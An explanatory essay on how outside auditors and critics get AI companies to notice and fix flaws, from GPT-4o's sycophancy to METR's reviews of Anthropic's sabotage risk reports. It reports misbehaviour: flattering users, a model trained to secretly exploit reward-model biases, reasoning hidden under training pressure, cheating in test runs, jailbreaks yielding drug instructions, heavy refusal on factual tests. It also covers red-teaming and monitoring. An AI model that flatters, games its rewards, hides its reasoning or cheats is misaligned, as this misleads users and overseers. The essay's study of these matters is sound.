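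Whether anyone listens to outside critics depends on more than their arguments. Sincerity helped in Nemeth's experiments even though the arguments stayed the same. Eminent opponents seem to discourage critics from speaking at all, and judging answers without names may reduce that problem. In the computer model in *Challenging the consensus*, a minority found it much harder to spread a better solution when it was small and faced pressure to conform, while trust between the groups made little difference. The minority also needed to agree among themselves from the start. Critics of AI companies may therefore struggle to be heard, because they often disagree with each other about what is wrong.

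It also helps to address a specific belief, as Peter McCluskey did with the forecaster who doubted that an AI could understand cause and effect. Someone who finds a flaw in an AI system can do the equivalent by giving the company a set of steps that its own staff can repeat. The staff can then confirm the flaw without trusting the critic or sharing the critic's assumptions, though they may still decide it doesn't matter.

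## How outside findings reach the makers of AI systems

Even a company's own testers can notice a problem without getting it fixed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began restoring the previous version the following Monday.

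OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update came to be released. It did well on the standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Experienced staff had also chatted with the model, and some of them said it felt slightly off. But they complained about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but its pre-launch checks didn't test for it. It had to weigh the good results against the staff's vague unease, and it decided to release the update.

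Those numbers were less independent than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its trial with users also relied on signs of approval, including the same kind of rating. People often like being agreed with, so the trial was likely to miss the fault that the training had encouraged.

The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the measurements overrule the testers. But a company can't cancel every launch that makes somebody uneasy, and OpenAI didn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI could instead have written a new test to investigate the testers' doubts. For instance, staff could have described terrible business plans to the old and new versions and counted how often each version praised them.

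OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also said it would block a launch over behaviour or personality problems even when the measurements looked good. It published its first sycophancy results with GPT-5 that August.

### Naming companies in public

OpenAI's testers worked for the company that had to act on their doubts. Outsiders often have to make a company listen, and one way is to publish its test results next to its competitors'. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three products that classify faces in photographs as male or female. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru sent each company its results, then named the companies in public.

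*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test a few months later with the same photographs and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies the first audit had left out.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, second audit | All errors, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
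| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. They might have improved anyway, and nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos, which were not tested, would have scored in that audit. But Amazon's product later made almost as many mistakes with darker-skinned women as IBM's and Face++'s had made before the publicity, so the audit probably made a difference. The improvement may be smaller on other kinds of pictures, because the companies knew which photographs the auditors had used.

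In 2019 America's National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs from 99 developers that check whether two photographs show the same person, and found that many wrongly matched pictures of different Black or East Asian people 10 to 100 times as often as pictures of different White people. Matching faces is a different task from guessing someone's sex, so a company could fix the flaw that Buolamwini and Gebru exposed and still have this one. *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2023) acknowledges that the real-world impact of such audits is hard to understand.

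### Whether access explains who finds a hidden aim

Buolamwini and Gebru could test the face-analysis products just by submitting photographs and comparing the answers. A flaw that a model conceals may be harder to find that way. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to secretly seek high scores from the programs that rate models during training, even by exploiting those programs' supposed biases. One such bias favored recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong.

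Four teams then had three days to investigate the model, knowing only that something might be wrong with it. Three teams received its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not discover it.

The result fits the idea that access matters, but four teams are too few to rule out differences between the teams. If one team was going to fail regardless of its access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least. The teams' methods are better evidence than the number of teams that succeeded, because the successful teams searched the training data and studied the model's internal workings, and the fourth team could do neither. A larger experiment could randomly assign several teams to each level of access, which would also show how much teams with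 the same access differ.

Success in this game may not carry over to a more realistic search. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit organisation that studies advanced AI systems, points out that the model's odd behaviour was common and easy to trigger. METR wasn't surprised that people with the training data caught it, and was more concerned about rare or sophisticated misbehaviour, which the game did not include.

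### Two laboratories test each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, and would give detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following a company's instructions when a user tried to override them, but easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in tests for made-up facts. OpenAI's models refused less often but made more things up.

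Anthropic found little in OpenAI's models that surprised OpenAI, which wrote that the weaknesses generally matched its existing research priorities. The main novelty was Anthropic's choice of topics to test, which included spirituality, bizarre behaviour and whistleblowing. But two laboratories that employ people with similar training may still share blind spots.

Tests are also somewhat less effective when borrowed from another laboratory. One of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations in which human red teamers had broken particular OpenAI models. Claude did well on it, but OpenAI itself warned that the red teamers had never had the chance to look for Claude's weaknesses. To get the full benefit of another laboratory's red teamers, a company needs them to test its model directly as well as share their old prompts, because people can adapt when an attack fails.

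### An outside review of a risk report

Outsiders can also check the arguments a laboratory makes about its models. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that there was very little risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would commit sabotage that contributed to a catastrophe. Before publishing it, Anthropic gave METR an uncensored draft and answered METR's questions.

One of METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning, and people read it for signs of bad intentions. If a company penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to hide that reasoning while still acting on it. Anthropic first told METR that it had put only negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

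METR made Anthropic check an answer that the company had been ready to rely on. METR hadn't noticed anything in the model that Anthropic's staff couldn't see. To prompt the check, it needed to know which assumption mattered and be in a position to ask about it.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write that the work with METR and with Anthropic's internal reviewers supported changes in training that should make models' written reasoning more reliable. They didn't accept every criticism. METR also couldn't check everything it was told. It wanted to compare the company's answers with individual employees' answers, but it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published.

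Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 employees it surveyed thought Claude Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), three had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and then counted their answers as negative. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured the employees.

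METR re-examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). By then Anthropic had disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The form was also flawed, because the lowest probability option was "less than 50 per cent". If all 16 people had thought there was a 40 per cent chance, the survey would still have shown that all of them considered it unlikely.

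METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, but agreed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied partly on its own tests and partly on months of public use that had produced no credible report of such abilities. Evidence from public use exists only after a release, so a review that depended on it would have come too late if the model had been dangerous.

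METR also noted that Anthropic's tests for bad intentions had missed some minor misbehaviour. In METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in 5, although METR hadn't checked the two models in exactly the same way. METR recommended that Anthropic use several different AI models, ideally backed up by people, to check whether training tasks reward a model for seeking power. Since AI judges often make the same errors, the human checks may matter more than the extra models.

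In March 2026, Anthropic revised the sabotage report and resolved eight of the issues METR had raised, two of them significant. Most were gaps in the argument, such as not specifying which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. Filling such gaps makes the argument easier to check but doesn't make the model safer.

### Protection for people who weren't invited

Unlike METR, most people who might find a flaw have neither an invitation nor a confidentiality agreement. Many companies' terms of service forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A researcher who tries could lose their account, and may fear a lawsuit under computer misuse laws.

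In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues propose that AI companies offer researchers two protections. The first is a promise not to take legal action against those who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. The second would protect their accounts, either by letting an independent body, such as a university, vouch for researchers or by giving suspended researchers a fair way to appeal. Neither would excuse someone who used a jailbreak to hurt people.

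Legal protection for outside researchers could also affect who tests AI systems. If a company approves each researcher, it may favour people it already knows or who share its view of what counts as a flaw. A legal threat deters a pharmacist working alone more than a university team with lawyers. A rule that protects anyone who behaves responsibly doesn't require the company to guess in advance who will notice something new.

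Testers also need somewhere to send what they find. Software companies often use coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it, and then publishes. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposes a similar system for AI, with a standard report form and company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw besides security bugs. It also proposes a shared centre to pass each report to everyone affected, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

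Staff may dismiss a report even if it includes steps they can repeat. If a chatbot recommends a lethal dose in only 3 of 20 attempts, an employee who tries once will probably see a safe answer. A pharmacist who reports the problem therefore needs to record the exact prompt, the model version and the number of attempts, and explain why the dose is dangerous.

Deadlines for publishing a flaw are harder to set for AI models than for ordinary software. A programmer can often repair a faulty line of code, but a model's flaw may return in another form after retraining. If the finder publishes on a fixed date, criminals may learn of a jailbreak that nobody knows how to stop. Without a date, the company can leave the report unanswered forever. The shared centre could decide when to publish and which details to leave out, if both the finder and the company trusted it.

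### Anthropic and Cathedral

Testers and companies can disagree about whether a test was done in good faith. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not their conversations with Claude or the model's weights. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

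Both could be right about the rules, since a firm can follow its profession's customs and still break a particular company's terms. It is also hard to say how far a tester should go. A tester who stops as soon as they get in can't prove that anything important was within reach, and the company can call the flaw trivial. But continuing may mean reading the private details of employees and customers who never agreed to take part.

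A legal safe harbour would help here only if it set the limits beforehand, for instance by letting testers confirm that a file exists but not copy it. Someone other than the company should also decide whether a tester broke the rules, because a company that has just been embarrassed has a reason to interpret them strictly. Outsiders have little basis for deciding who was right about the rules in this dispute, but the intrusion was real either way.

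### From invitations to legal duties

Companies can also withdraw an invitation. As described earlier, Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test one of its models before release in September 2026. Companies can change their promises too. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic for its commitments to outside audits but urged it to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause.

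Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making some of this compulsory in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Under his plan, laboratories building the most advanced models would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside them. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training.

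David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping regulation to suit itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The danger is real because large laboratories can afford tests and paperwork that might ruin a smaller rival, and if they help write the tests, their own blind spots could become part of the official standard.

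A rule can benefit a company and still be good. Amodei's plan is aimed at the leading laboratories, which limits the burden on small firms, though not on a startup that hopes to catch up. Much would depend on who appoints the evaluators and whether they can publish without permission. Sacks's charge will be hard to answer if the laboratories choose the evaluators. If a public body chooses and pays them, the laboratories will give up some of their current control.

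### Whether worried staff should leave

Evaluators already inside AI companies face a different choice, whether to stay or leave. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

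One objection to Bengio's advice is that the remaining evaluators could become more alike. Suppose ten people review a model that has a subtle, dangerous flaw. Two of them worry about that sort of danger and each has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the flaw, while each of the other eight has a 5 per cent chance. If they search independently, the chance that somebody notices is about 83 per cent. If the two worried reviewers leave and the company replaces them with people like the other eight, that chance falls to about 40 per cent.

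The two could still test the model from outside. If less access cuts each one's chance of noticing to 20 per cent, the chance that somebody inside or outside notices is about 62 per cent. In this example, their departure weakens the search even though they still take part.

The objection assumes the company would act on the two reviewers' findings. If managers routinely overrule them, staying achieves little, and their presence may reassure the public without good reason. People who resign can also speak more freely. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation.

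Some people who worry about the risks stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was one of the two internal reviewers of its 2025 sabotage report, put the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 per cent, while judging current models to be low-risk. Nobody has published figures on how the departures changed the range of views inside the laboratories. Someone deciding whether to leave can consider whether their last few serious objections changed anything. They have less to lose by leaving if their objections never lead to changes, but would be hard to replace if they often do.

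### Critics who reject the test itself

Some outsiders object to what the companies are trying to achieve, rather than to a flaw in a model. In September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks, because the real goal is understanding and solving a problem is only a proxy for it.

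This criticism resembles the complaint about GPT-4o's user ratings. In both cases, a company optimizes for a measurement that usually goes along with what people want. But the mathematicians can't give a company steps to reproduce the fault, and another correct proof wouldn't answer their criticism. A company that took them seriously could instead measure, for example, whether mathematicians who have studied an AI's proof can use its ideas on a new problem.

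The declaration didn't stop the practice. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results. It may have heard the objection and decided that the results outweighed the harm. That would be a choice about values, which testing the model couldn't settle.

### Closeness and independence

METR's reviews show why testers want to be close to a laboratory. METR could correct the claim about training pressure only because Anthropic answered its private questions. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of METR's model evaluations, 12 of which were partnerships with the developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

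The same access gives a company power over the people testing it. For its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR agreed that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and METR published serious criticism, but a tester may soften a report to avoid a veto.

METR negotiated better terms for a larger exercise, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. None of them could veto the public report. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any company could have dropped out without METR telling the public. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing the likely findings. METR also admits that its need for good relationships affected some decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly established nor very relevant,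 and it seldom resisted companies' requests to remove details.

An evaluator can get access to a company's models without taking its money. METR is funded mostly by donations and accepts none from AI companies or their current employees, though companies give it a large amount of free use of their models. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that payment strongly affects what auditors report. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit even when the true figures were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the factories then polluted less.

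Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging an AI system, which few people have the skills to do. Many of those people might want a job at a laboratory one day, and a central fund wouldn't remove that temptation. Requiring evaluators to wait a year before joining a company they have tested might remove it, but would also discourage some of the best candidates.

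Testers who work closely with a laboratory and testers who keep their distance are useful for different things. Testers need deep access to answer questions about training data or internal safeguards, and those who get it should have the right to publish and shouldn't depend on the laboratory for money. Anyone can check how a public chatbot treats a grieving user or answers in Punjabi, and a critic who wants nothing from the company can report the result bluntly. If both kinds of testers examine the same model, the distant ones can also report problems that the close ones have become too polite to mention.
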